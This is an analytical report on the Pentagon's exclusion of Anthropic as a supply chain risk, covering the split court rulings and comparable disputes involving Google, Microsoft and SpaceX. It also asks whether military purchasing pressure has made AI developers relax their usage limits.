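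The Pentagon can also object that this comparison leaves out the enemy. If Chinese drones choose targets in a second and American drones wait for a person, American forces may lose battles they would have won with a less accurate but faster system. But Anthropic's prohibition would contribute to those defeats only if Claude were useful in such drones, and a general-purpose language model is an unlikely choice for them.

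### Who should judge that a model is ready

Anthropic argues that Claude is not ready for the forbidden uses, which implies that a test could establish whether it is. The Pentagon has a good claim to run that test because it knows the weapons, the terrain and the rules its forces follow, and much of that information is secret. Anthropic has little direct knowledge of how Claude performs in military work.

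Anthropic knows things that the Pentagon doesn't, including how it trained the model and where earlier versions failed. In a sensible evaluation, the developer would identify the weaknesses it knows about, and military testers would build realistic trials around them. If the two disagreed about the results, the Pentagon would normally decide, as it does for aircraft and missiles.

But the argument for relying on the Pentagon's judgment depends on its testing being careful and independent. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, the proposed cut to the testing office and Michael's own part in approving autonomous weapons are reasons for a supplier to hesitate before giving up its limit.

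If the Pentagon fixed those problems, Anthropic would have a much weaker case for keeping the weapons prohibition on grounds of reliability. The two sides could agree in advance on an acceptable error rate, the trial conditions and an independent office to run the trials, and the prohibition could end once Claude passed. Such a test could not settle the argument over surveillance, because it could measure how many innocent people Claude wrongly flagged but not whether the government should be building profiles of them.

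## What courts have said about penalizing a supplier that refuses

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws, and challenges under each go to different courts, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. In a federal trial court in San Francisco, it challenged the designation under Section 3252, the narrower law, along with Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's post. It brought the second case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, the only court that may review an exclusion under the Supply Chain Security Act. Anthropic won most of the first case in August 2026 and lost the second in September.

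The courts split partly because the laws define a supply chain risk differently. The judges also disagreed, on largely the same facts, about what the Constitution required.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress wrote Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalized technology industry had left Pentagon networks open to attack. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." The Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives similar powers to the heads of other agencies. The table draws on how the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit described the two laws.

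| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it covers | National security systems | Covered information technology |
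| Warning to the supplier | The law itself requires none | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay if national security is urgently at stake |
| Milder measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | The agency head must find that none is reasonably available |

Under Section 3252, the government has to show that the supplier is an adversary. Where the wording is "any person" instead, it does not, so even an American company that wishes the Pentagon well can count as a risk. The verbs also differ in what they imply about intent. "Subvert" usually implies bad faith, but a company can "manipulate" its own product, in the sense of shaping how it works, without meaning any harm. The judges in Washington disagreed about whether Congress had meant to cover that kind of well-intentioned manipulation.

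### The injunction in March and its refusal in April

Anthropic sued in California on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. The injunction suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation, but left the government free to do anything it could lawfully have done before the February 27 posts. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay.

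On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026). They also said the case raised "novel and difficult questions," according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, and they sped up the case, accepting that Anthropic might suffer harm that a later victory could not repair.

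In April, the three judges decided only who should bear the risk while the case continued. Blanche, the acting attorney general, called their order "a resounding victory for military readiness," Fox News reported, but that was premature. One of the judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, later voted for Anthropic.

The harm looked much larger in the California case, where Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, assuming it lost all its business with federal agencies and defense contractors. By April 8, Lin had suspended the measures that threatened most of that business.

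### Lin's ruling on free speech

Lin decided the California case on August 27. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

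The government argued that the case involved a contract negotiation and no speech. Lin answered that people can argue about matters of great public importance while negotiating a contract, and that the limits on the government's use of advanced AI are one. She drew her evidence of motive mostly from the government's statements. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's conduct in the press was one reason its risk level had risen.

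The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the Pentagon had bought Claude with the two prohibitions for two years without calling them a risk. Hegseth's January memorandum weakens that reason, because it had changed what the Pentagon required of every supplier. Her stronger reason drew on the government's other claim, that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If that is true, signing would not have removed the risk, and the refusal to sign can't fully explain the penalty.

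Courts give the government more leeway to respond to speech by its employees and contractors than to speech by the general public, because it has work to get done. Lin held that this leeway did not apply. She reasoned that ending a contract is an exercise of contractual power, but that the government had used sovereign power when it barred Anthropic from every agency, told private companies to shun it, and made a public example of it. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test that gives the government more leeway.

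At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

### Process and the limits of Section 3252

Lin also ruled that the government had to warn Anthropic and hear its side before punishing it. The Constitution requires a fair procedure when the government both damages a company's reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier that applied the same principle to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company." An emergency can justify acting first, but she found no evidence of one. The Pentagon decided when to install any new version of Claude, so it could have listened to Anthropic before accepting one.

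Michael had written that Anthropic's restrictive terms amounted to an "operational veto" and therefore met Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. Lin disagreed because the law targets covert attacks, and Anthropic had stated its position openly. In Lin's view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on its terms.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps that protect against misuse of the power. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent six identical letters that did not discuss any. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

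The government conceded these errors but called them harmless. Lin answered that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. That is hard to believe, given that his post ended "This decision is final." But the legal test favored Anthropic, because an agency that skips a required step has to show that skipping it clearly made no difference.

### The ban on unrelated business

The government conceded that no law authorized Hegseth's order that military contractors end all commercial activity with Anthropic, and it asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant the order literally. She refused because he had never withdrawn it and the Pentagon could have enforced it without an announcement, by giving future contracts to companies that obeyed. Several law firms had already sent their clients alerts about the order.

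Section 3252 gives the Pentagon no power over a contractor's work for private clients, which is the clearest legal limit to come out of the dispute.

### What the government won in California

Anthropic also argued that Trump lacked constitutional or statutory power to order all agencies to stop using its products. It lost that claim because it cited procurement laws only in passing and did not show that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The court ruled against the ban because the government imposed it as retaliation and without a fair procedure, and left open whether a president could lawfully order such a ban in other circumstances.

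The Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve's board, the National Endowment for the Arts and the Executive Office of the President won on every claim because Anthropic had no evidence that they had carried out the orders. Five other defendants, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on a narrower claim about unauthorized sanctions because they had taken only interim steps, but they lost on free speech and due process.

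### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The judges reached their result by combining three phrases in the definition. They reasoned that Anthropic is "any person," that it "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that a refusal can "deny" the government a function of the product. They said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion.

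The exclusion also had to be necessary, with no milder measure reasonably available. Anthropic said the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. The majority answered that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every prime contractor's possible uses of Claude. Lin had seen no sign that the Pentagon considered alternatives, and she pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already address risky subcontractors.

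The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but it treated refusing a contract term as a business decision, not speech. Otherwise, any supplier that lost a contract after rejecting its terms could claim retaliation if it had publicly explained its reasons.

The majority found the late notice harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, more than two weeks after the determination. Anthropic responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider. The court said Anthropic could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped, because it had "already mounted a failed challenge." The court also rejected the constitutional claim, finding that the Pentagon had needed to move quickly and had given Anthropic a fair chance to respond afterward.

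This is the weakest part of the ruling. Hegseth had publicly committed himself before Anthropic could respond, so his refusal to change course in June is poor evidence of what he would have done with an open mind in February. The danger was also supposedly too urgent for advance notice, yet the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove the product. A week or two of notice would have delayed the removal very little, even if, as the Pentagon could argue, a slow removal needs an early start.

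### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson argued that the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. Because the word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," she wrote, it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its limits and put them in a contract, so it had not deceived anyone. She concluded that Congress had not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

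She also said that if the company that replaced Anthropic ever wanted to set its own limit on use, it would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

The passages that Bot Mutiny quotes show that Henderson argued in dissent that Anthropic did not fall within the act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes the dissent as arguing that it did.

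The wording gives the majority's reading some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others need no malice. It also replaced "subvert" with "manipulate" eight years after writing the earlier law, and courts usually assume that a change in wording reflects a change in meaning.

But if "manipulate" covers any deliberate choice about what a product will not do, the definition would cover nearly every software company, and a supplier would have to depend on the secretary's judgment about whether exclusion was necessary. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to different threats.

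Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a facial recognition model openly trained not to identify children, and refuses to remove that limit at the Pentagon's request. On Lin's reading of Section 3252, the Pentagon can't designate the company, because the company isn't an adversary and hasn't subverted anything. Henderson would reach the same result under the Supply Chain Security Act. Under the majority's reading, the company meets the definition, and the secretary may exclude it after making the required findings.

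### How far the rulings conflict

The two courts agree that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit also said it had "no quarrel" with the other court's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252, so both courts could be right about what the two laws mean.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had responded to a refusal. They may have differed because they were judging different measures. Lin considered the government-wide ban and the designation together with the posts, which were full of insults about Anthropic's views. The D.C. Circuit had to judge only the exclusion from Pentagon work. But both designations rested on Michael's memorandum, in which he complained about Anthropic's public statements as well as its terms.

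The conflict matters less in practice than it might seem, because only the D.C. Circuit can review actions under the broader law, the Supply Chain Security Act. That act is the obvious choice for a future secretary who wants to exclude another technology supplier, and Lin's ruling doesn't bind the D.C. Circuit. Her ruling is more useful against measures the act does not authorize, such as a boycott of a supplier's private business.

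### What the rulings allow today

| | Current position |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon | May keep Claude off its own systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |
| Military contractors | May use Claude and deal with Anthropic in work unrelated to the Pentagon |
| Civilian agencies covered by Lin's order | May choose whether to buy Claude, but may not exclude Anthropic to carry out Trump's February order |

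A contractor may find it difficult to keep Claude out of only part of its business. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* cites lawyers at Blank Rome who suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The exclusion could therefore have some of the effect of Hegseth's unlawful boycott, although no law requires contractors to stop using the products entirely.

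Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and the ruling conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions.

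Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most requests for rehearing by the full court. Even if the court agrees to rehear the case, the exclusion will stay in force unless the judges also suspend it.

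The government's Ninth Circuit appeal concerned only the March injunction. Both sides had asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin ruled in August. A final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction, so the government would have to appeal the August ruling to overturn it.

### What the rulings mean for other suppliers

Groups and individuals who disagree about much else have filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology filed one jointly (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Catholic moral theologians and a taxpayers' group also filed briefs, as did 149 former judges together with the Democracy Defenders Fund. Rozenshtein, the law professor who had analyzed Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, filed one too.

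Trade associations mainly worry about unpredictability. In a brief that Lin quoted, several said their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process." The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, objected to the September decision in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The association thinks the decision widens the conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

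That worry is well founded, particularly for suppliers that build limits into their products. The majority's theory depends on a company shaping what its model will do, and OpenAI's filters fit that description at least as well as Anthropic's contract terms do. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement and shows no sign of wanting to exclude the company. But if a later secretary objected to the filters, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying it had been open about them and meant well.

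Free speech advocates worry that the D.C. Circuit's decision could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. A group of 38 AI company employees had warned Lin that the penalties would discourage debate among the people who best understand how the technology could go wrong.

Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, Anthropic would have been excluded even if it had refused privately. But contractors who have read Hegseth's posts may reasonably think that arguing in public makes the punishment worse. If they stay quiet, the public would learn less about what the Pentagon asks its suppliers to do, including when a supplier gives in.

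The government's supporters reply that the ruling forces nobody to accept an all-lawful-uses clause. They argue that a supplier can keep its limits and sell to everyone else, and that it loses only work the Pentagon was entitled to give to another company. Thayer agreed with Lin that the words "national security" should not end a court's review, but thought she gave too little weight to operational uncertainty.

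That is a fair account of the exclusion's formal effect, but it omits the official finding that the company endangers national security. Customers outside the military may take that finding seriously, so a supplier deciding whether to keep a limit now has to consider how they might react as well as the contract it might lose.

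## Other disputes between security agencies and technology suppliers

Technology companies had disputed limits on use with military customers before the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Four of these disputes are covered by enough documents and public statements to allow comparison: Google's drone work for the Pentagon, Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon, Microsoft's partial withdrawal from an Israeli intelligence unit, and SpaceX's restrictions on satellite internet in Ukraine. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic looks unusual beside them, mainly because there is no public sign that any of the other buyers punished a supplier for its terms.

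### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI for analyzing drone footage under Project Maven. The contract was part of a push by Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, to win government customers, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google had no written rule about this kind of work, so the employees who protested the contract were asking for a new limit.

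The contract became public in March 2018. By mid-April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Google to cancel it. Google insisted that the work was "non-offensive," Fortune (2018) reported, and Greene apologized to staff for signing before the company had ethical guidelines. She promised to take on no more such work until the guidelines were in place. The protest still grew, to more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations by Firstpost's count. On June 1 Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract.

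The Pentagon had little visible part in this argument. The employees could threaten to quit and to embarrass the company. The Pentagon could hire another supplier, since other technology giants had wanted the contract (The Intercept, 2019).

Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019, although people often say that the employees' protest stopped the work. Google also made no promise to stay out of other military AI contracts, according to The Intercept (2018). The protest changed what Google sold, but the Pentagon continued the project without Google, and by 2026 the military was using Claude inside Palantir's version of Maven.

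### Israel's Nimbus contract

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government, including its military, with cloud computing and AI tools. The government set the terms before choosing its suppliers. A Google lawyer warned executives in December 2020 that the company would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government." Israel would also be able to change the contract unilaterally.

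The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) includes the warning and passages from Israeli contract documents. Under those documents, an "adjusted" service agreement replaces the companies' standard terms, and the government "may make any use of any service" in the supplier's catalog. The documents also rule out any restrictions, including "permitted use" rules, on third-party software sold through a Nimbus marketplace.

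Google has repeatedly said that its ordinary terms of service and acceptable use policy apply to Nimbus. Those terms forbid uses that can cause death or serious harm. But Israel's finance ministry says the adjusted terms for Nimbus are confidential, so outsiders can't check how much of Google's policy remains in them.

Google was more pessimistic about the contract in private than in public. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal report from early 2021 in which Google expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the service. According to the report, customers could use it for any purpose that did not violate the law applying to them. This is in effect an all-lawful-uses clause under which Israel decides what is lawful.

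A later internal report said Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away." When reporters asked a finance ministry lawyer whether a supplier could end the service, he replied that under the tender "the answer is no."

Before they signed the Nimbus contract, Israel could threaten to choose another bidder and Google could threaten not to bid. Google estimated that its Israeli data center could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and other private customers. A consultancy hired by Google advised it to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military. Google went ahead, and by signing it gave up most of its ability to object. Employees also protested against Nimbus, including with a boycott in 2021, but the contract remained in place.

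### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The recordings reportedly came from broad surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Seven weeks later, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services.

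Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, explained the decision to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that Microsoft does not look at customers' content in this kind of investigation, so its reviewers had worked from financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. They found evidence of Israeli use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of *The Guardian*'s account. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

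Although Microsoft ran the servers, it learned only from journalists that a customer might be breaking its rules. After an earlier inquiry of its own, Microsoft (2025) said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. The September decision does not contradict that finding, which concerned harm rather than surveillance, but the May statement did not mention the recordings.

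Employees had pressed the company throughout. A group called No Azure for Apartheid organized repeated demonstrations, and protesters entered Smith's office in late August, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use*. The Israeli defense ministry could turn to another supplier. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If the ministry did so, Microsoft stopped contributing to the surveillance, but the Palestinians whose calls were recorded gained very little.

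Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry and still sells it software, cloud services and AI services such as translation. Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that the company had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active.

The company is now strengthening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts. Nimbus suggests that this timing is right, because a supplier that finds a problem later may have signed away its right to act on it.

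### SpaceX and Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX began supplying Ukraine with terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, shortly after Russia invaded in February 2022. A year later, the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said SpaceX had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. She said the service was "never never meant to be weaponized" (Roulette, 2023). Ukrainians reacted with puzzlement and some anger, according to Fortune (2023).

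Shotwell's explanation was hard to reconcile with SpaceX's American business. GovExec's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2024) noted that the US Army used Starlink in experiments meant to help soldiers fire on targets more quickly. SpaceX seems to have objected to what Ukraine was doing under its particular terms, rather than to military targeting in general.

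Money also caused friction, because SpaceX wanted the US government to pay more of the cost of serving Ukraine. According to a case study from Harvard's Belfer Center, the continuing service suggested that Washington had agreed to pay at least some of it. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine but kept the terms secret. Ukraine also began using Starshield, SpaceX's military-grade system.

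Despite the Pentagon's funding, SpaceX and Ukraine disagreed over how Ukraine could use the commercial service. In October 2026 SpaceX imposed a speed limit on terminals in Ukraine, which disrupted military communications. Ukrainian officials said the company gave no warning. The interruptions lasted about 10 days, according to Carter's *Musk* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on October 24 that Ukraine had broken the terms by using Starlink "for offensive drone strikes to kill people" and that the company had closed the "loophole." Ukrainian officials disputed that Ukraine had broken the terms, according to ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026).

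Musk said Starlink's commercial service was for "civilian or defensive use," but according to the passage from Starlink's website quoted in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026), the service is not intended for offensive or defensive weaponry. A customer who relied on Musk's description might therefore break the written terms.

A speed limit is also a crude way to enforce either version. SpaceX only has to know how fast a terminal is moving, not what it is for. The reported limit of 100 miles per hour cuts off fast attack drones while leaving ambulances connected. But it would also cut off a fast drone sent to intercept a Russian one, and it might leave a slow attack drone connected.

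Ukraine had little leverage over SpaceX because it had no other satellite network of similar scale, so it turned to American politicians. President Volodymyr Zelensky thanked members of Congress, the State Department and President Trump for their help, and said the service was again running at the speeds Ukraine needed. One of his advisers said the 100-mph cap remained. These statements could both be true if the earlier restrictions had also cut off slower vehicles. In that case, Ukraine had regained its ordinary communications but not the use that Musk objected to.

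Even the Pentagon has had trouble bargaining with SpaceX. During the war with Iran, SpaceX argued that the Pentagon should pay more for Starlink (Jeans, 2026, *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*). That dispute was about price rather than permitted uses, but a supplier without a close rival is in a strong position in either kind of dispute.

### What seems to decide the outcome

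The table compares the four cases on the conditions most likely to matter. Some entries on switching suppliers are judgments, since no buyer has published what switching would cost.

| | Rival suppliers | What the supplier could see | Buyer's cost of switching | Outside pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Several | The general purpose of the work | Apparently manageable | Employees opposed the work | Google left when the contract ended |
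| Nimbus | Several before the award | Very little | Probably high once agencies had moved their data | Employees opposed the work | Israel's terms remain in force |
| Microsoft | At least one other cloud | Business records, but not content | Apparently manageable for the data at issue | Employees and the press opposed the work | Microsoft cut some services |
| Starlink | None of similar scale | At least how fast terminals moved | Very high | Ukraine and its American supporters wanted service restored | SpaceX restored service but reportedly kept a speed cap |

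The number of rivals a supplier has doesn't predict very well whether it will keep a limit. Google and Microsoft both stopped some work for buyers that could use other suppliers, and SpaceX restricted a buyer that couldn't. The number of rivals better predicts how much the limit affects the buyer. Maven continued without Google, but Ukraine's army lost communications it needed when SpaceX restricted its service.

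Competition among suppliers also helps a buyer more before it signs a contract than afterward. Israel could make its terms a condition of bidding because several companies wanted the work. Hegseth's standard clause works similarly.

A supplier's ability to see how customers use its product matters only if it can also act on what it sees. SpaceX could do both, so it didn't need help to enforce its limit. Microsoft could switch services off, but it relied on a newspaper's reporting to know where to look. Google expected to see little of how Nimbus was used and had accepted terms that left it few ways to respond. Anthropic was worse off than Microsoft on classified networks because it could neither monitor the military's use of Claude nor switch the model off.

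Having employees close to the customer does not necessarily solve this problem, because they may be forbidden to report a breach or may not want to. Under the Nimbus arrangements, a team of Israeli Google employees with security clearances could receive government information that they were not allowed to share with Google. Microsoft's internal investigation examined whether staff in Tel Aviv had felt torn between the company and the Israeli military, people familiar with it told Ynetnews. Several of the employees managing projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit.

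Employee pressure succeeded at Google in 2018 but failed there over Nimbus, so it can't be enough by itself. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 campaigns against AI systems, including these two. It attributes the difference largely to the Nimbus contract, which it says prevents Google from withdrawing its services. More generally, it finds that a strong coalition could not make up for the lack of an enforceable way to bring about change.

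The length of the contract probably mattered as well. Google's managers could satisfy the Maven protesters by waiting nine months and not renewing the contract, which broke no commitment. Google had no equally easy way to leave Nimbus. Israel wrote the Nimbus terms after the Maven protests and had an obvious reason to guard against a repeat, though no published document states that motive.

Employees may also have less influence than they once did. Google dropped its published ban on weapons work in 2025, and Nolan (2026) judged in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google's staff had limited leverage over the company's new Pentagon deal. At Microsoft, the effect of the protests is hard to separate from that of *The Guardian*'s reporting. The company acted only after the newspaper gave it specific allegations to investigate, but the protests may have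 made the allegations harder to ignore.

The other four cases are least helpful in explaining why the Anthropic dispute was so severe. Israel and Ukraine were foreign customers of American companies, so neither could shut its supplier out of the American market. The Pentagon had more power over Google in 2018, but there is no public evidence that it threatened to use that power. Anthropic faced a buyer that could also have it declared a national security risk, and none of the other cases shows how a supplier behaves under that kind of threat.

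### Disputes that never become public

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of rivals, visibility, switching costs and public pressure, especially when several of these change at once. The cases are also unrepresentative. Pi and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their much larger collection, which depends on public sources and so overrepresents disputes that attracted attention.

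The bias from counting only public disputes could be very large. Suppose 100 suppliers object to something a military customer wants to do. Ten of the disputes become public, and the supplier keeps its limit in six of them. The news coverage would be the same whether the other 90 suppliers quietly gave in, so that limits survived in only 6% of all cases, or the other 90 buyers quietly accepted the limits, so that they survived in 96%.

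Buyers and suppliers sometimes settle limits on use in private, with either the buyer accepting the supplier's limits or the supplier accepting the buyer's terms. The Pentagon used Claude under the two prohibitions for more than a year before a dispute over them became public. Google accepted the Nimbus terms privately, and the public learned what they might allow only because internal documents leaked and Israel had posted an overview of the contract on a procurement website.

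## Whether purchasing power has made AI developers less cautious

Nobody can count how often suppliers make concessions in private, so the next best test is to compare what each large developer allowed before and after the Pentagon's pressure. A developer's caution shows in the uses it forbids, the promises it gets from a buyer, and what its models refuse to do. These don't always change together, because a company can sign looser terms and still sell a model that refuses many requests.

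The pressure began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier in January 2026 and announced Anthropic's exclusion on February 27.

### Four ways a buyer can reduce caution

| | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | A supplier drops a limit to win or keep business | The supplier's terms before and after, and a record of the buyer asking for the change |
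| Replacement | The buyer moves work from a stricter supplier to a more permissive one | Records of which models do the work, and on what terms |
| Deterrence | Other suppliers see the penalty and stop asking for limits they wanted | Drafts or internal messages in which a supplier abandons a limit because of the example |
| Models made to order | The buyer pays for a version trained to refuse less | Contract requirements about refusals, and the same test run on military and public versions |

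Replacement can be mistaken for concession. If the Pentagon moves a task from Claude to a model with looser terms, the limits on that task loosen even though no developer has changed its position. Deterrence is the hardest to detect, because a supplier that never proposes a limit leaves no draft showing that the limit was removed.

### Changes that came before the pressure

OpenAI and Google had relaxed their policies well before the Pentagon made its demand. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to use AI for surveillance or for technologies mainly meant to injure people. The Intercept cites both changes as signs of how far the industry has moved from its early commitments.

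The pressure of 2026 can't explain either decision, but the prospect of defense work might. Both companies signed prototype agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025. A buyer with a large budget can influence suppliers without demanding anything, because they may remove obstacles to its business on their own. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

The July 2025 contracts also complicate Anthropic's reputation as the exception. All four companies, including Anthropic, agreed to work with the Pentagon to refine models for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems." Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that such terms cast doubt on the companies' stated limits on military use. But "autonomous systems" can mean supply trucks or software agents as well as weapons, so Anthropic could have done this work without breaking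 its own prohibition.

The same Pentagon contracts also called for some caution. The companies were to forecast the risks of their own products and brief the department on them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that this leaves companies to report on themselves. That is a conflict of interest, but if the Pentagon had wanted only models that did whatever it asked, it would have had little reason to request the forecasts.

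### The four developers before and after

| | Before the fall of 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A looser usage policy for Pentagon work than for commercial customers, and a model trained to refuse less | Offered to drop every restriction except the two prohibitions, kept those, and lost the Pentagon's business |
| OpenAI | Ban on military use removed; prototype contract | All lawful uses on classified networks, with three stated red lines and filters that OpenAI runs |
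| Google | Pledges on weapons and surveillance removed; prototype contract | Any lawful government purpose, with a reported duty to adjust filters at the government's request |
| xAI | Prototype contract | Any lawful purpose, with no publicly known exceptions |

The clearest concession came from Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company agreed to remove most of its restrictions after the Pentagon demanded it remove all of them. However, Anthropic offered these changes for a contract the two sides never signed, and the military may never have used Claude under the looser terms.

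Anthropic made most of these concessions in ordinary bargaining. It doesn't seem to have conceded anything more in response to Hegseth's threats of February 24 or the exclusion that followed, although Michael thought a deal was close as late as March 4. After Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two prohibitions, and it has kept them since.

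The evidence that the Pentagon replaced a more restrictive supplier is stronger. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. In September, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Most of the classified work that the military once did with Claude, under two flat prohibitions, now runs on models whose suppliers accept all lawful uses. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not have to give up any limits on use for this to happen.

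The practical effect of the change is less certain, because Anthropic knew of nobody in the military who had run into either prohibition. The Pentagon has replaced stricter promises with looser ones, but OpenAI's filters may be stronger technical safeguards than those in Claude Gov.

It is harder to say what OpenAI and Google conceded. OpenAI says it kept its red lines, though it tied most of them to existing law. After the Pentagon's demand, Google reportedly took on a duty to adjust its filters. This looks like a concession, but too little is public about Google's earlier military terms to show what it gave up. xAI has no known earlier limit to compare.

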